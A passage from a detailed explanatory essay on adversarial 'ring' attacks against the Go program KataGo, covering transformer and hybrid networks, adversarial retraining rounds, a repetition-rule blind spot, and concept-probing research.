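The objection that KataGo can solve other problems with liberties inside a group is less damaging. Wu's reply rules out interior liberties as the explanation, but it doesn't show what the network does wrong when a group forms a loop. The network might treat the ring as a wall around dead stones and the whole interior as the ring's territory, without counting anything twice.

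Wu's edits are evidence against this alternative. A network that treated surrounded stones as dead should have made the same mistake on the boards where he broke the ring but left the inner stones surrounded. The network could still have learned to credit the interior only when a single group forms the entire wall, and the edits cannot distinguish that rule from repeated counting. Adding liberties one at a time could distinguish them, because a rule about walls gives no reason to expect each liberty to count several times.

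Tseng and colleagues have since directly tested the part of Wu's claim that concerns convolutions. They trained a transformer to play Go, without KataGo's stack of three-by-three convolutions, and ring attacks beat it too.

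## Whether the convolutional design is to blame

The transformer built by Tseng and colleagues misjudged cyclic groups even though it lets every point draw on the whole board. This is some evidence against the explanation that KataGo misjudges them because each point exchanges information only with its neighbours. However, a second research team's network, which combined convolutions with a whole-board mechanism, did better than a purely convolutional one, though in an easier test.

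### Other programs share the fault

Wu found the same misjudgement when he checked Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, so the cause cannot be specific to KataGo. He says in the forum discussion with RobertJasiek that he ran those checks in about 2020 or 2021.

Without further training, the adversary of Wang and colleagues won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both at superhuman settings. It won these games by capturing rings. Despite the low rates, both programs may misjudge rings as badly as KataGo does. Two programs with the same blind spot can still choose different moves when they rate several almost equally. The adversary had learned which moves KataGo tends to choose, so another program could spoil the trap without recognising the danger. Wu's checks measure the networks' judgements directly, so they are better evidence of whether the programs share the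 weakness.

These programs have too much in common for us to tell what causes their shared weakness. The open-source ones all use convolutional networks and learned from self-play games, in which large rings are rare. Tseng and colleagues report that the attack also beats Golaxy, a closed-source program that they assume has the same design.

The team first tried to separate these factors by enlarging the kernels, the small windows that determine which nearby points feed into each new number. KataGo's are mostly three points wide. The team trained convolutional networks with larger kernels, and the problem did not improve. The trial was inconclusive because the networks learned from old KataGo games and could have picked up the error from KataGo's play. Also, a larger kernel allows a network to use more distant points but does not force it to. If the network counts liberties repeatedly, there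 is little reason to expect an improvement anyway, because a count that travels three points per layer would still go round the ring, only sooner.

### A Go program built on attention

For a cleaner test, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a design developed for recognising images. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would have less trouble with rings.

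The transformer pads the 19-by-19 board to 20 by 20 and divides it into 100 patches of two by two points. In each layer, every patch i receives a weighted average of information from all the patches:

y(i) = a(i,1) × v(1) + a(i,2) × v(2) + … + a(i,100) × v(100).

Here v(j) is the information that patch j supplies, and the weights a(i,j) are positive numbers that add up to one. The network computes the weights for each board from the contents of the patches, a step called attention. A patch in one corner can use information from the opposite corner after a single layer. KataGo's global pooling also gathers information from the whole board, but it sends the same summary to every point, whereas attention lets each patch weight the others differently.

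The team kept KataGo's inputs and output heads and used much the same training method. They began with a four-layer transformer, then moved to eight layers and finally 16. Each larger network started by learning from the games of the smaller ones. None of the games came from a convolutional program, so the transformer could not have copied the error from one.

Its training took 563 days of computing on a V100 processor, less than 3% of the estimate for the 2022 KataGo network. It was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of search but still very strong. The team estimates its rating at 3863 with 32,768 visits per move, just below the highest human rating on record, and at 3974 with 65,536 visits. A version with 64 parallel search threads played 1000 ranked games on KGS and reached ninth place on the server. It also won two of three games the team commissioned against professionals.

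### Rings against the transformer

The original adversary, which had not trained against the transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary against the transformer, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, where the transformer should be stronger than any human.

The extra training took 409 V100 GPU-days, nearly three-quarters as much computing as the transformer's own training. With the original adversary's training included, the attack used more than four times as much computing as its victim. The experiment shows that a transformer can have the weakness, but not that an attacker starting from nothing would find it with little computing.

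One of the lost games on the project's page *Vision transformer* shows that capturing the stones inside a ring does not always save the ring. The adversary claimed the centre at move 17, and the transformer completed a ring around its stones at move 248. At move 255 the transformer captured the inside group, as a beginner would. The adversary then established a new group in the empty space. By move 283 nothing could save the ring, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

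Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits, and found this the easiest of the attacks he reproduced for the paper. He kept many liberties on the groups surrounding the ring, so the transformer could not escape by capturing one of them at the last moment. It could escape only by detecting the danger early.

Losses like these could come from poor play in crowded positions, so the team also tested a pair of boards that differ by one stone. They built an 11-by-11 position that contains a ring and that Black is winning. At 512 visits, over ten trials, the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. When the team swapped one stone to break the ring, the figure fell to 1.7%. With 2048 visits the transformer judged the ring position correctly too, giving White 6.5%. This is only one pair, but the transformer showed the same pattern that Wu and Wang and colleagues had found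 in KataGo, and did so with search switched on.

As a control, the team trained a ten-block convolutional network by a similar procedure, and it became about as strong as the eight-layer transformer. The adversary tuned against the transformer also beat this network without training against it, so the adversary was not exploiting a quirk of attention. In both designs, vulnerability to rings appeared early in training and grew with playing strength. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower strength than the transformer, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust at a given playing strength.

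That trend also helps answer the objection that the transformer had too little training to judge rings. More training might eventually have corrected the weakness, but the training it received made it more vulnerable.

One could also object that the transformer's 16 layers are too few. Tseng and colleagues reply that a network with too few layers should do better on small boards, where it has less to process, yet the transformer was still highly vulnerable on 13-by-13 boards. But a six-by-six ring has 20 stones on a board of any size, which weakens this reply. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem.

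### What a view of the whole board leaves unsolved

The transformer's losses do not show that it avoids repeated counting. A network that can use information from every stone at once still has to compute which stones belong to the same group, and whether two distant stones connect depends on the stones between them.

One fast method would be to join short stretches of stones into longer ones. If each layer can double the length of a stretch, five layers can extend it from one stone to 32. On a ring of 20 stones, a stretch of 32 overlaps itself, so a liberty total built up in the same way would count the shares of 12 stones twice. The count would go wrong for the same reason as in a convolutional network, but in fewer steps.

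Attention also makes a correct method easier. The network could give all the stones of a group the same label, then have each stone collect information from every stone with that label. Each stone would count once, whether the group was a line or a ring. The transformer evidently did not learn to do this reliably, but we cannot tell from its losses what it learned instead.

The two-by-two patches may have made the task harder, because a single patch can contain stones of both colours or from two separate groups. The network has to distinguish these stones while passing the patch's information around as a unit.

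### A network that mixes both designs

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2024) reports more encouraging results. Its network, ResTNet, alternates between convolution and attention. The version tested on rings has ten blocks, of which the fourth, seventh and tenth use attention. It treats each of the 361 points on the board as a separate unit instead of merging them into patches. The comparison network also has ten blocks, all convolutional. Both networks learned from the same million games between strong human players on Tygem, an online Go server.

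The first test used 24 games containing rings, taken from the collection that Wang and colleagues had published. Ju and colleagues gave both networks an ownership head, with outputs from −1 for White to 1 for Black, and measured its mean squared error. The error is 0 if every output matches the true owner, 4 if every output is at the opposite extreme, and 1 if every output is 0, which favors neither player.

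The convolutional network's average error was 2.58. In 11 of the 24 games its error was above 3.5, so it often gave the wrong answer with near certainty. ResTNet reduced the average to 1.07, which is a large improvement but still slightly worse than rating every game as even. ResTNet's error was above 1 in 11 of the games.

In the second test, each network played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions in which the ring was already on the board. The attack succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% of games against ResTNet. ResTNet did better from every position, but its results varied widely. The attack against it never succeeded from one position and succeeded half the time from another.

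So adding attention to a small convolutional network helps it defend rings against this adversary. But each game began after the ring had formed, so the test does not show how often the adversary could reach such a position against ResTNet from an empty board. More importantly, nobody trained the adversary against ResTNet. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost only 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, but then lost 78% to a tuned one, even with far more search, so the win rate of a fixed opponent can greatly understate how vulnerable a network is.

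The improvement may also not be specific to rings. Ju and colleagues tested the networks on 166,500 ladders, which are long diagonal chases that a distant stone can decide. They froze each network and trained only a small extra output to predict whether the defender escapes. Accuracy was 59.15% with the convolutional network and 80.01% with ResTNet. Attention seems to help a small network with long-distance patterns generally, which may be why results improved on rings too. A test on similar groups with the ring broken would have shown how much of the convolutional network's error was due to the loop.

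The two studies do not contradict each other. On nine-by-nine boards, Ju and colleagues found that a network made only of attention blocks won 39.85% of its games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 54.60% for one made only of convolutions and 60.80% for the best mixture. Convolutions seem useful for local fighting, and a mixed network can add long-range information without giving that up. A mixture could therefore handle rings better than either design alone, but a fair comparison would require training an adversary against each network.

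### KataGo's own transformers

The notes for KataGo version 1.16.5, from May 2026, list experimental support for training transformers, although the playing engine could not yet run the trained networks. Within months, transformer networks were in ordinary use. KaTrain, a program for playing and analysing Go with KataGo, comes with a ten-block transformer that it describes as stronger per visit than the best 18-block networks and about as fast. AI Sensei promises its customers "fewer misreads in complicated fights" from the new networks.

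Neither description includes a test on rings, and greater strength can't replace one, because the networks of Tseng and colleagues became more vulnerable as they grew stronger. A good result on rings would also be hard to interpret, because some of KataGo's recent training games start from ring positions. A transformer that learned from them might succeed because of those games rather than attention.

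### What could still explain the error

The networks tested so far differ in design and in the games they learned from:

| Network | Design | Learned from | Result on rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 KataGo network | Convolution | Self-play | Confidently wrong |
| Transformer of Tseng and colleagues | Attention | Self-play | Wrong at 512 visits on the test board; loses 78% of games to a tuned adversary |
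| Comparison network of Ju and colleagues | Convolution | Human games | Usually wrong, often confidently |
| ResTNet | Convolution and attention | Human games | Much better, but still often wrong |

With convolutions ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits may have little reason to explore, so it could settle on a way of judging groups that works in those games but fails on rings. However, the networks in the last two rows of the table learned only from human games and still misjudged rings, which is evidence that self-play isn't necessary for the fault. Ju and colleagues expect that self-play would make ResTNet more robust. Their comparison network is imperfect evidence because it was small and bad at ladders, so some of its errors may reflect general trouble with distant information. Self-play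 may still make the fault worse if neither copy of the program attacks rings.

All four networks probably learned from very few large rings. Wu, posting as lightvector, says the naive way of counting works on more than 99.9% of data from natural games. He adds that even professional games contain too few rings to provide enough training examples.

The transformer's one loss to a professional supports this explanation. Ryan Li beat it with the "flying dagger", a difficult corner opening that early versions of KataGo also misplayed. KataGo's developers fixed this by adding positions from the opening to its training. Tseng and colleagues did not have those positions, and their transformer appears to have developed the same weakness despite its different design. Li agreed to avoid the opening in a second game, and the transformer won.

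Scarce data explains why training doesn't correct an error, but not why so many networks make the same error with such confidence. With so few examples, some networks might instead have underestimated the safety of rings or given uncertain evaluations. Something in how the networks generalise must push them towards the same error. Tseng and colleagues mention deep learning in general as a possible cause. All these networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments that reduce the error on the training examples, and rare rings add little to that error. But this explanation is too broad to test by itself, because no strong Go program that learned another way is available for comparison. It also doesn't explain why attention helped ResTNet.

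The evidence best supports a combined explanation in which rings are too rare to correct a rule that works almost everywhere else, and the network's design affects how badly that rule fails. A direct test would train convolutional and attention networks on games where large loops are common. A poster in the same thread as lightvector relayed one option, toroidal Go, in which opposite edges of the board join, so even a straight row of stones can close on itself. If both designs learned to judge loops, scarce data would be the main cause, but if only the attention network did, the convolutional design would again be the most likely cause. KataGo's developers chose a simpler remedy and began adding ring positions to its ordinary training games in December 2022.

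## Whether training on rings teaches the network to judge them

Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt come up naturally in less than 0.1% of games. In professional play, he says, a notable case appears only every few years and usually makes the Go news. The 2022 KataGo network had learned from about 57 million games, which may have included as many as 57,000 such rings. A human would need far fewer to learn to judge them, but training reduces the average error over all games, and rings hardly affect that average.

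By a rough calculation, misjudging rings adds very little to the network's average loss. If one game in a thousand contained an unsettled ring and the network gave 99% to the wrong player in every one of them, each of those games would score 4.6 on the −ln(p) measure used earlier. This would raise the average over all games by only 0.0046. A slightly better judgement of ordinary positions could reduce the average by more than a perfect understanding of rings.

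### Starting games with a ring on the board

The obvious remedy is to include more rings in training. Tseng and colleagues report that since December 2022 KataGo's official training has started 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions based on the original adversary's strategy. The developers added more positions as online players found other kinds of ring, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. Nearly all the other games were still ordinary self-play.

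In a seeded game, two copies of the current network play from a stored position that already contains a ring, and the network then trains on that game. It should learn the positions closest to the capture first, because the search can find the capture from there and both copies will play correctly. Once the value head rates those positions accurately, a search that starts a few moves earlier can reach them and return the right value, so later networks can learn the earlier positions too. In the discussion with RobertJasiek, Wu wrote that the learning has to "propagate backward". He said the newest network had improved a lot, but mostly in positions shortly before the capture. He expected it to remain quite exploitable by anyone who made the loss inevitable much earlier.

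About two months after the change, Wu also reported that the network's predictions for many ring positions had shifted dramatically. The predictions were still improving with each new network, although some kinds of ring seemed harder to learn. He took the shift as further evidence that rings had been rare. If they had already appeared in a few tenths of a percent of games, adding that many again should not have made such a difference.

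### New attacks on the retrained networks

By May 2023, the training had enabled KataGo to beat the original adversary in most games. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, reports 2000 games against that month's KataGo network playing without search. The adversary won 5.9% of them, compared with 100% against the 2022 network. KataGo won one game by 367.5 points, which means it held the entire board. With search, a network trained this way never loses to the original adversary, according to Tseng and colleagues.

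Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training against the May 2023 network. After another 168 million steps, the adversary won 47% of its games at 4096 visits, and 7 of 40 at 100,000. It still captured rings, but now built them in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

The new location probably did not mislead the network, because a convolutional network applies the same calculation at every point. A ring it evaluates correctly in one place should look much the same a few points away. However, stones near a side have different room to make eyes or escape than stones in a corner, and the tuned adversary may also have changed the fight in ways that are harder to describe.

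Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise twice, each time starting from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network. The table shows the results. The computing figures give each adversary's additional training in days on a single V100 processor.

| KataGo network | Time spent on seeded training | Additional attack training | Adversary's wins at 4096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
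|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 2223 days, from scratch | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 1155 days | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 1098 days | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 293 days | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

Each row has a different adversary, and some were better attackers, so the rising win rates in the last three rows do not mean that KataGo was getting worse at rings. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network also played the December 2023 network, which it had never met in training, and won 35% of those games at 65,536 visits. The adversary trained against the December 2023 network had won only 27%.

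The decline in the computing needed for the attacks is also hard to interpret. *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's summary of the research, describes the new attacks as harder to find than the original because they required more computing. That is true of the totals for the ring attacks in the table, which include the training of the adversary that each one started from. But the last step took the least computing, although its victim had received the most training on rings. Tseng and colleagues do not think the May 2024 network was easier to exploit. They suspect that a long curriculum had slowed the previous adversary and that it had happened upon a narrow kind of ring that was difficult to improve.

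That previous adversary builds nearly the same arrangement of stones inside the ring every time, unlike the original. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it had to specialise because fewer kinds of ring still worked after the seeded training. In February 2024 KataGo's developers added the adversary's positions to the training games. By May the adversary's win rate at 4096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%.

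The network learned the new lessons faster than the first ones, which had taken several hundred million training steps. It may have built on what it had already learned about rings. But the share of seeded games had also grown since December 2022, which could explain the difference equally well.

Two games by Pelrine suggest that the December 2023 network had learned something about the danger. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes how he copied both of the newer attacks by hand. In a game from May 2024, with KataGo at 512 visits, he threatened to cut off a tail of stones attached to the ring. Connecting the tail would have lost the whole ring, and KataGo avoided it. After he captured the tail, KataGo could have saved the ring, with a considerable lead, by capturing some of the stones inside it, but it played elsewhere and lost. This is weak evidence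 of learning, because a search of 512 visits might have ruled out the connecting move without the new training.

The second game, from July 2024, is more suggestive. KataGo, searching with 4096 visits, used move 142 to make an eye for its ring, although it could still have gained points elsewhere. But one eye is not enough to keep a group alive, and over the next fifty moves KataGo let Pelrine surround the ring. He failed more than 20 times before the first of these attacks worked, but only twice before the second did.

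### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers add ring positions after somebody finds them. Tseng and colleagues tried to run the same race automatically, to see whether a network would eventually run out of weaknesses. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original adversary and repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train the victim further, with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate stops improving.
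2. Freeze the new victim and train the adversary further until it wins often enough or uses up its computing budget.

The victim's share of games against the adversary was more than 200 times KataGo's initial share of seeded games. The two shares are not equivalent, because a game from an empty board may take a hundred moves or more to produce a ring, while a seeded game starts with one. But the team did not need anyone to choose positions by hand.

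Each victim soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on. The nine rounds of defence took a total of 282 days of V100 computing, compared with 5114 days for the nine rounds of attack.

The victims rarely won every game against the adversaries. In the first round their win rate levelled off after 14 days of computing, and the team trained for another 47 days in the hope of a perfect score. In the ninth round it stayed at about 97% throughout. These adversaries are weak players that repeat one plan, and a human who understood the plan would hardly ever lose to it.

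A network can fail at this kind of training by repeatedly forgetting how to defend against one attack while it learns to defend against the next. But with at least 16 visits, each victim usually beat all the adversaries from previous rounds. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the victim's store of training games, which was large enough to hold games from every round. Forgetting therefore cannot explain why new attacks kept working.

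The victims from rounds five to eight were probably no safer than the earlier ones, though at the time it looked as if the defence might be winning. The first two adversaries had advanced to victims with 1024 visits, but the adversaries in these four rounds got no further than 64. The team then trained the ninth adversary for longer, and it beat every victim from every round, even at 4096 visits. The previous four adversaries seem to have got stuck refining the first strategy that worked a little.

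The team also trained two adversaries that had never played the intermediate victims, and both learned to capture rings. One began from an early checkpoint of the original adversary, before it specialised in rings, and the other from the finished version. The team named them after their habits. The atari-adversary leaves many stones where the victim could capture them on the next move, and the stall-adversary passes on its first few turns.

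| Adversary against the final victim | Training, as a share of the victim's | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth adversary | 26% | Not reported | 59% | 42% |
| Atari-adversary | 5% | 81% | 4% | Not reported |
| Stall-adversary | 9% | 91% | 5% | Not reported |

The two low win rates at 4096 visits are the best evidence that the nine rounds produced a lasting improvement. The final victim had never played these two adversaries before, but it almost always beat them with this moderate amount of search. At the same setting, the original adversary had won 97% of its games against the network the final victim descends from.

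The result may be partly due to weaknesses in the two new adversaries. Neither trained against opponents using more than 512 visits, though the same is true of the ninth adversary, which still wins at 65,536. Some adversaries find a plan that works against deeper search and others do not, and Tseng and colleagues could not predict which would. The atari-adversary had stopped improving when the team ended its training, but more training might have produced a sudden jump like the original adversary's, which came after a few hundred days of computing with little progress.

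The defence also weakened the network in ordinary games. With 4096 visits on each side, the 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final victim, a lead of about 115 Elo points. KataGo's developers want the strongest possible program for ordinary games, so they have a reason to use far fewer ring games.

### How the rings differ

The differences that defeat the network are small by human standards. In the first round, the adversary kept a small living group inside the ring and led the victim to give the ring an eye. In the second, it put a very large group inside. In the fourth through sixth rounds, it claimed an area and let the victim invade, and the victim's invading stones cut off a few of the adversary's stones and closed the ring around them. In the seventh and eighth, the inside group contained one to three ko fights. The ninth adversary also used ko fights at first, then settled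 on a small diamond of stones.

The atari-adversary's rings look the most unusual. They contain bamboo joints, a common shape made of two pairs of stones with a gap between them. If the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner plays on the other and the stones stay connected. The adversary surrounds a ring that depends on such joints and then plays into one of the gaps. The victim connects, as it would in almost any other game, although capturing any of the adversary's many loose stones would be better. Connecting uses up one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captures the ring on the next move.

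A Go player can deal with all of these by checking what they would check for any other group, which is whether the ring has two eyes, whether it can connect to safety or capture something, and, if none of these is true, who wins the race. The answers and the saving move vary. For example, the living group inside the first kind of ring cannot be captured, so the victim has to save that ring some other way. But Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur could find the right defence to their attacks almost every time.

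### Separate cases or too few examples

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the network has not learned what the rings have in common, and that strong Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes even after training on many positions in which the shape decides the game. The network learns to handle the kinds of ring it has met, but this learning does not carry over smoothly to the next kind. It did learn something, since it now beats the old attacks, and Wang and colleagues found changed activations in the later layers of ring-trained networks.

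Wu interprets the same results differently. In the comments on *Beyond the Board* he argued that ring fights are a vast family and that the network has seen too little of it. He listed some of the ways in which they vary:

- how large the ring is, and whether its stones connect solidly or loosely
- whether it has no eye, a small one or a big one, since an eye of four or more points behaves differently in a fight
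- whether the group inside is alive, dead or undecided
- whether the ring is racing an outside group, making eyes, or both
- how many liberties each group has, and whether an attacker needs a ko or a preparatory move to fill them
- whether there is another ring inside the ring

Ten features with two options each would allow 1024 combinations, and many of Wu's features have more than two options. Wu points out that ordinary capturing races vary as widely, and that some are difficult even for professionals who have studied them all their lives. The network handles ordinary races well because self-play produces so many of them, but it has seen far fewer races that involve a ring.

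An adversary has no reason to explore this variety, because once it finds a kind of ring that the network misjudges, it can win by repeating that kind. Wu therefore attaches little importance to which kind any one adversary settles on. Even if a network judged 99% of ring types correctly, an adversary that had found one of the others could still win most of its games. So the high win rates prove that the network still misjudges some kinds of ring, but not how many.

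The two accounts partly agree. Wu accepts that what the network knows about ordinary large groups does not carry over well enough to rings, which is itself a failure to generalise. The accounts differ on what more examples would achieve. If the network learns only separate cases, every new kind of ring will need its own examples, but if it has merely seen too few rings, more examples should eventually let it judge unfamiliar ones correctly too.

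One result favours the first account. The adversary with the narrow, repetitive ring shape beat all the KataGo networks of one design from March 2023 until February 2024, even though they were already training on other kinds of ring. In February the developers added the adversary's own positions to the training, and the attack soon stopped working. This evidence is imperfect, because the adversary had trained against some of these networks and so had searched for a ring that they misjudged. But it also beat the networks released before August 2023, which it had not trained against.

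The final victim's success against the atari-adversary and stall-adversary at 4096 visits favours the second account. Its training included much more varied rings than KataGo's had at first, and it did fairly well against two kinds that were new to it, at least when it searched. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a full defence, because defending against any one attack takes so little compute.

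A test using rings that no adversary had selected would separate the accounts better than either result does, but nobody appears to have published one. An experimenter could sort ring positions into kinds by Wu's features, then train networks on a growing number of kinds and hold back the rest. The experimenter would also make a version of each held-back position with the ring broken by one enemy stone. If the network's errors on the unfamiliar closed rings shrank steadily as it trained on more kinds, Wu would be right that it needed more examples. If its errors on each kind stayed the same until that kind was added to the training, the network would be learning each kind separately.

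### A blind spot about repetition

While looking for new attacks on the December 2023 network, Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. They trained an adversary from an early checkpoint that did not yet specialise in rings, and it learned to make KataGo give away two stones at a disastrous moment. The adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits, after about 6% as much training as KataGo had received.

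The trick depends on the rule that forbids any move that recreates an earlier board:

1. KataGo has a single stone inside the adversary's area and adds a second one next to it, although the pair has no chance of surviving.
2. The adversary captures both with one stone.
3. KataGo would normally capture that stone in return. But this would leave one KataGo stone where there was one before the gift, so the board would repeat and the rule forbids the move.
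4. The adversary uses the extra time to make a second eye, and a group that should have died is now safe.

Some versions of the rule forbid repeating a board position only if the same player is to move. These versions would allow the recapture, because the position recurs with the other player to move. KataGo's inputs include which version applies and a map of the moves that the repetition rule currently forbids. Even under the more lenient version, the gift would gain KataGo nothing.

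A game on *Positional adversarial training* shows that the habit can look harmless. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It offered its first gift at move 206, when the gift did not affect the result, and several more after that. At move 263 the adversary made an eye for an otherwise dead group, so that another gift would revive it. KataGo offered one at move 344 and a second, elsewhere on the board, at move 366, and lost by 10.5 points.

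One commenter on *Beyond the Board*, gwern, suggested that the gift might work as the ring attacks do, by delaying the disaster until it was too far ahead for the program's search to reach. Wu disagreed, because the whole sequence is only two or three moves long and both the policy head and the value head misjudge it. This is also why moderate extra search corrects the mistake more easily than it corrects mistakes about rings.

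Wu found that the network's outputs did not change when he switched the version of the repetition rule, even in positions where the rule decides the game. He suspects that the network has overgeneralised. The version of the rule is irrelevant in well over 99.9% of positions, and the shape the adversary uses is fairly common in real games, where the moves usually come in a different order and the gift does no harm. The network seems to have learned that the shape is safe and missed the one situation where it isn't.

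Rarity therefore causes KataGo to make confident errors even when no large shape is involved and the input contains the necessary information. Double counting around a loop cannot explain the gift attack, so a theory of the ring weakness need not explain every blind spot, and fixing one may not fix the others. Humans found the gift attack less useful than the cyclic attack. Pelrine won with it in March 2024 against KataGo without search, but all his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the stones.

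The developers added positions from the gift attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, together with the new ring positions. Against the May 2024 network, the gift-adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. The ring attack that the developers trained against at the same time had also almost stopped working, and only a newly trained adversary showed that other rings still succeeded. Tseng and colleagues do not report training a new gift-adversary against the May 2024 network, and the adversary they did train against it was already a specialist in rings. It is therefore unclear whether training fixed this small, well-defined blind spot while failing to fix the weakness to rings.

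### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a measured ring attack on any KataGo network released after May 2024, and the program has changed considerably since then. The update log on KataGo's training site records the first network of a larger, 28-block design on 2 May 2024. Tseng and colleagues left that design out of their study because their modified version of the program could not run it. On 8 April 2026 the project began using a still larger network for its self-play games, with 40 blocks and 768 channels, trained by outside contributors. The transformer networks followed within months.

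KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specially trained versions, describes training on known mistakes as still under way through 2025, although it does not list rings by name. The page also warns that a very small network posted in April 2025 may be even weaker than other Go networks when very large groups or capturing races are involved. At least in 2025, the project still regarded such fights as a general weakness of neural networks in Go.

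The most recent assessment of the ring attack is the opinion of Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Frank Lantz interviewed in *Go Lives* in August 2026. They discussed a match in which Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap. Morse said that rings played no part in Shin's wins and that the well-known versions of the attack no longer work, because the developers trained KataGo on the positions it misjudged. He believes many other patterns still mislead the program, and that people could understand them, though less easily than the ring. He finds them uninteresting because the developers can train each one away once somebody reports it.

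Morse is probably right about the well-known versions, because the original attack had stopped working by 2023. But the May 2024 network had also learned to beat the attacks whose positions the developers had added to its training that February, and another kind of ring still beat it in most games. Finding that ring took 293 days of V100 computing.

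## Whether KataGo has the concept of a safe group

In ordinary games, KataGo is better than any human at judging which groups will live, but it is worse than a beginner at judging some ring-shaped groups. Some people conclude that it never learned what a safe group is, and others that it learned the concept with a flaw. They disagree partly because they use different tests for having a concept.

A group is safe if the opponent cannot capture it as long as its owner answers every threat correctly. This definition covers groups of every shape. Having the concept could mean any of these things:

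- Readability: a researcher can tell from the numbers inside the network whether a group is safe.
- Use: the network's moves and forecasts depend on that information.
- Coverage: the network's judgement works for every kind of group under the definition.

Even professionals misjudge difficult groups, so coverage should require that errors depend on how hard a group is to judge, rather than that every judgement be correct. KataGo fails this requirement on the matched boards that differ by one stone. A human would find the ring and the broken ring about equally easy to judge, but KataGo gets only one of them right.

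### Reading concepts from a chess network

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in a network that had learned chess entirely from self-play. They defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. One simple concept is 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others came from Stockfish 8, a chess program that scores positions with hand-written formulas for features such as king safety and threats. The team wrote another 116.

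For each concept they trained probes, which are small models that predict the concept's value from one layer of the network. A probe takes a weighted sum of the layer's 16,384 activations, and a penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe has little capacity to work out the concept by itself. For concepts with a range of values, the team trained each probe on 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. They scored it by

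r² = 1 − (the probe's total squared error) / (the total squared error from always guessing the average).

A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and one that always guesses the average has an r² of 0. For Stockfish's overall evaluation, r² exceeded 0.75 after ten of the network's 20 layers, from step 64,000 of the million training steps onwards. Probes never predicted some concepts well, and many of these concerned pawns.

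For ordinary groups, KataGo passes a similar test almost by design, because its ownership prediction for an occupied point largely depends on whether the group there survives. A network can also learn this kind of information without being trained to predict ownership. In 2017 Wu examined a small network that he had trained only to predict human players' moves, and found activations that a Go player would recognise as a map of territory.

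A probe's high score on ordinary positions would be very weak evidence that it judges rings correctly. If one test position in a thousand contained a large ring, a probe that judged 95% of ordinary positions correctly and every ring wrongly would still be right 94.9% of the time.

The probe's worst errors would be more informative. McGrath and colleagues looked at the 0.05% of positions where their probe for Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. The probe seems to have picked up that capture from the network, while Stockfish's formula can leave it out because Stockfish's search will play it out anyway. If a probe for group safety were trained on KataGo and tested on enough positions with rings, those positions should stand out among its worst errors. That test might have revealed the weakness without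 an adversary.

A probe also cannot distinguish a concept from a confounder, something else that usually occurs with it. For example, if KataGo counts liberties by passing totals along a group, its count would match the true count on nearly all ordinary groups, so a probe trained on ordinary games could not distinguish the two.

The usual remedy is to change the concept and nothing else, but McGrath and colleagues note that this is hard in chess. If a queen under attack is shielding its own king, moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check, so two concepts change together. Rings in Go are easier to work with, because replacing one stone can open a ring without changing its liberties or its safety.

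### Using a concept in play

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) combined probes with tests of play, because a network can hold information without using it. It studied an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game without captures in which two players take turns filling cells and the first to connect two opposite sides of the board wins. It tested nine concepts, including the bridge, which is two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the owner fills the other, much as with a bamboo joint in Go.

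For the probes, the team generated 2,500 boards per concept. They compared each probe's accuracy with that of a second probe, trained on boards whose cells they had scrambled in a fixed way. Scrambling preserves the information but destroys the structure of the game, so the difference in accuracy measures how much the network has learned about the concept. For the tests of play, they built 100 boards per concept. For concepts that help a player connect, the program had to make the right moves to win.

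By the end of training, the program could use all the concepts that help a player connect. It did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills them. A player who understands dead cells should never play in them, but the program did so in 25% of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that it may not avoid wasted moves when they don't change the outcome.

KataGo's neglect of a ring differs from this kind of indifference because the ring decides the result in the games KataGo loses. A network that correctly predicted the ring's capture would forecast a loss, but KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99%. Its habit of giving away two stones is closer to the Hex case, because losing them is harmless in nearly all games.

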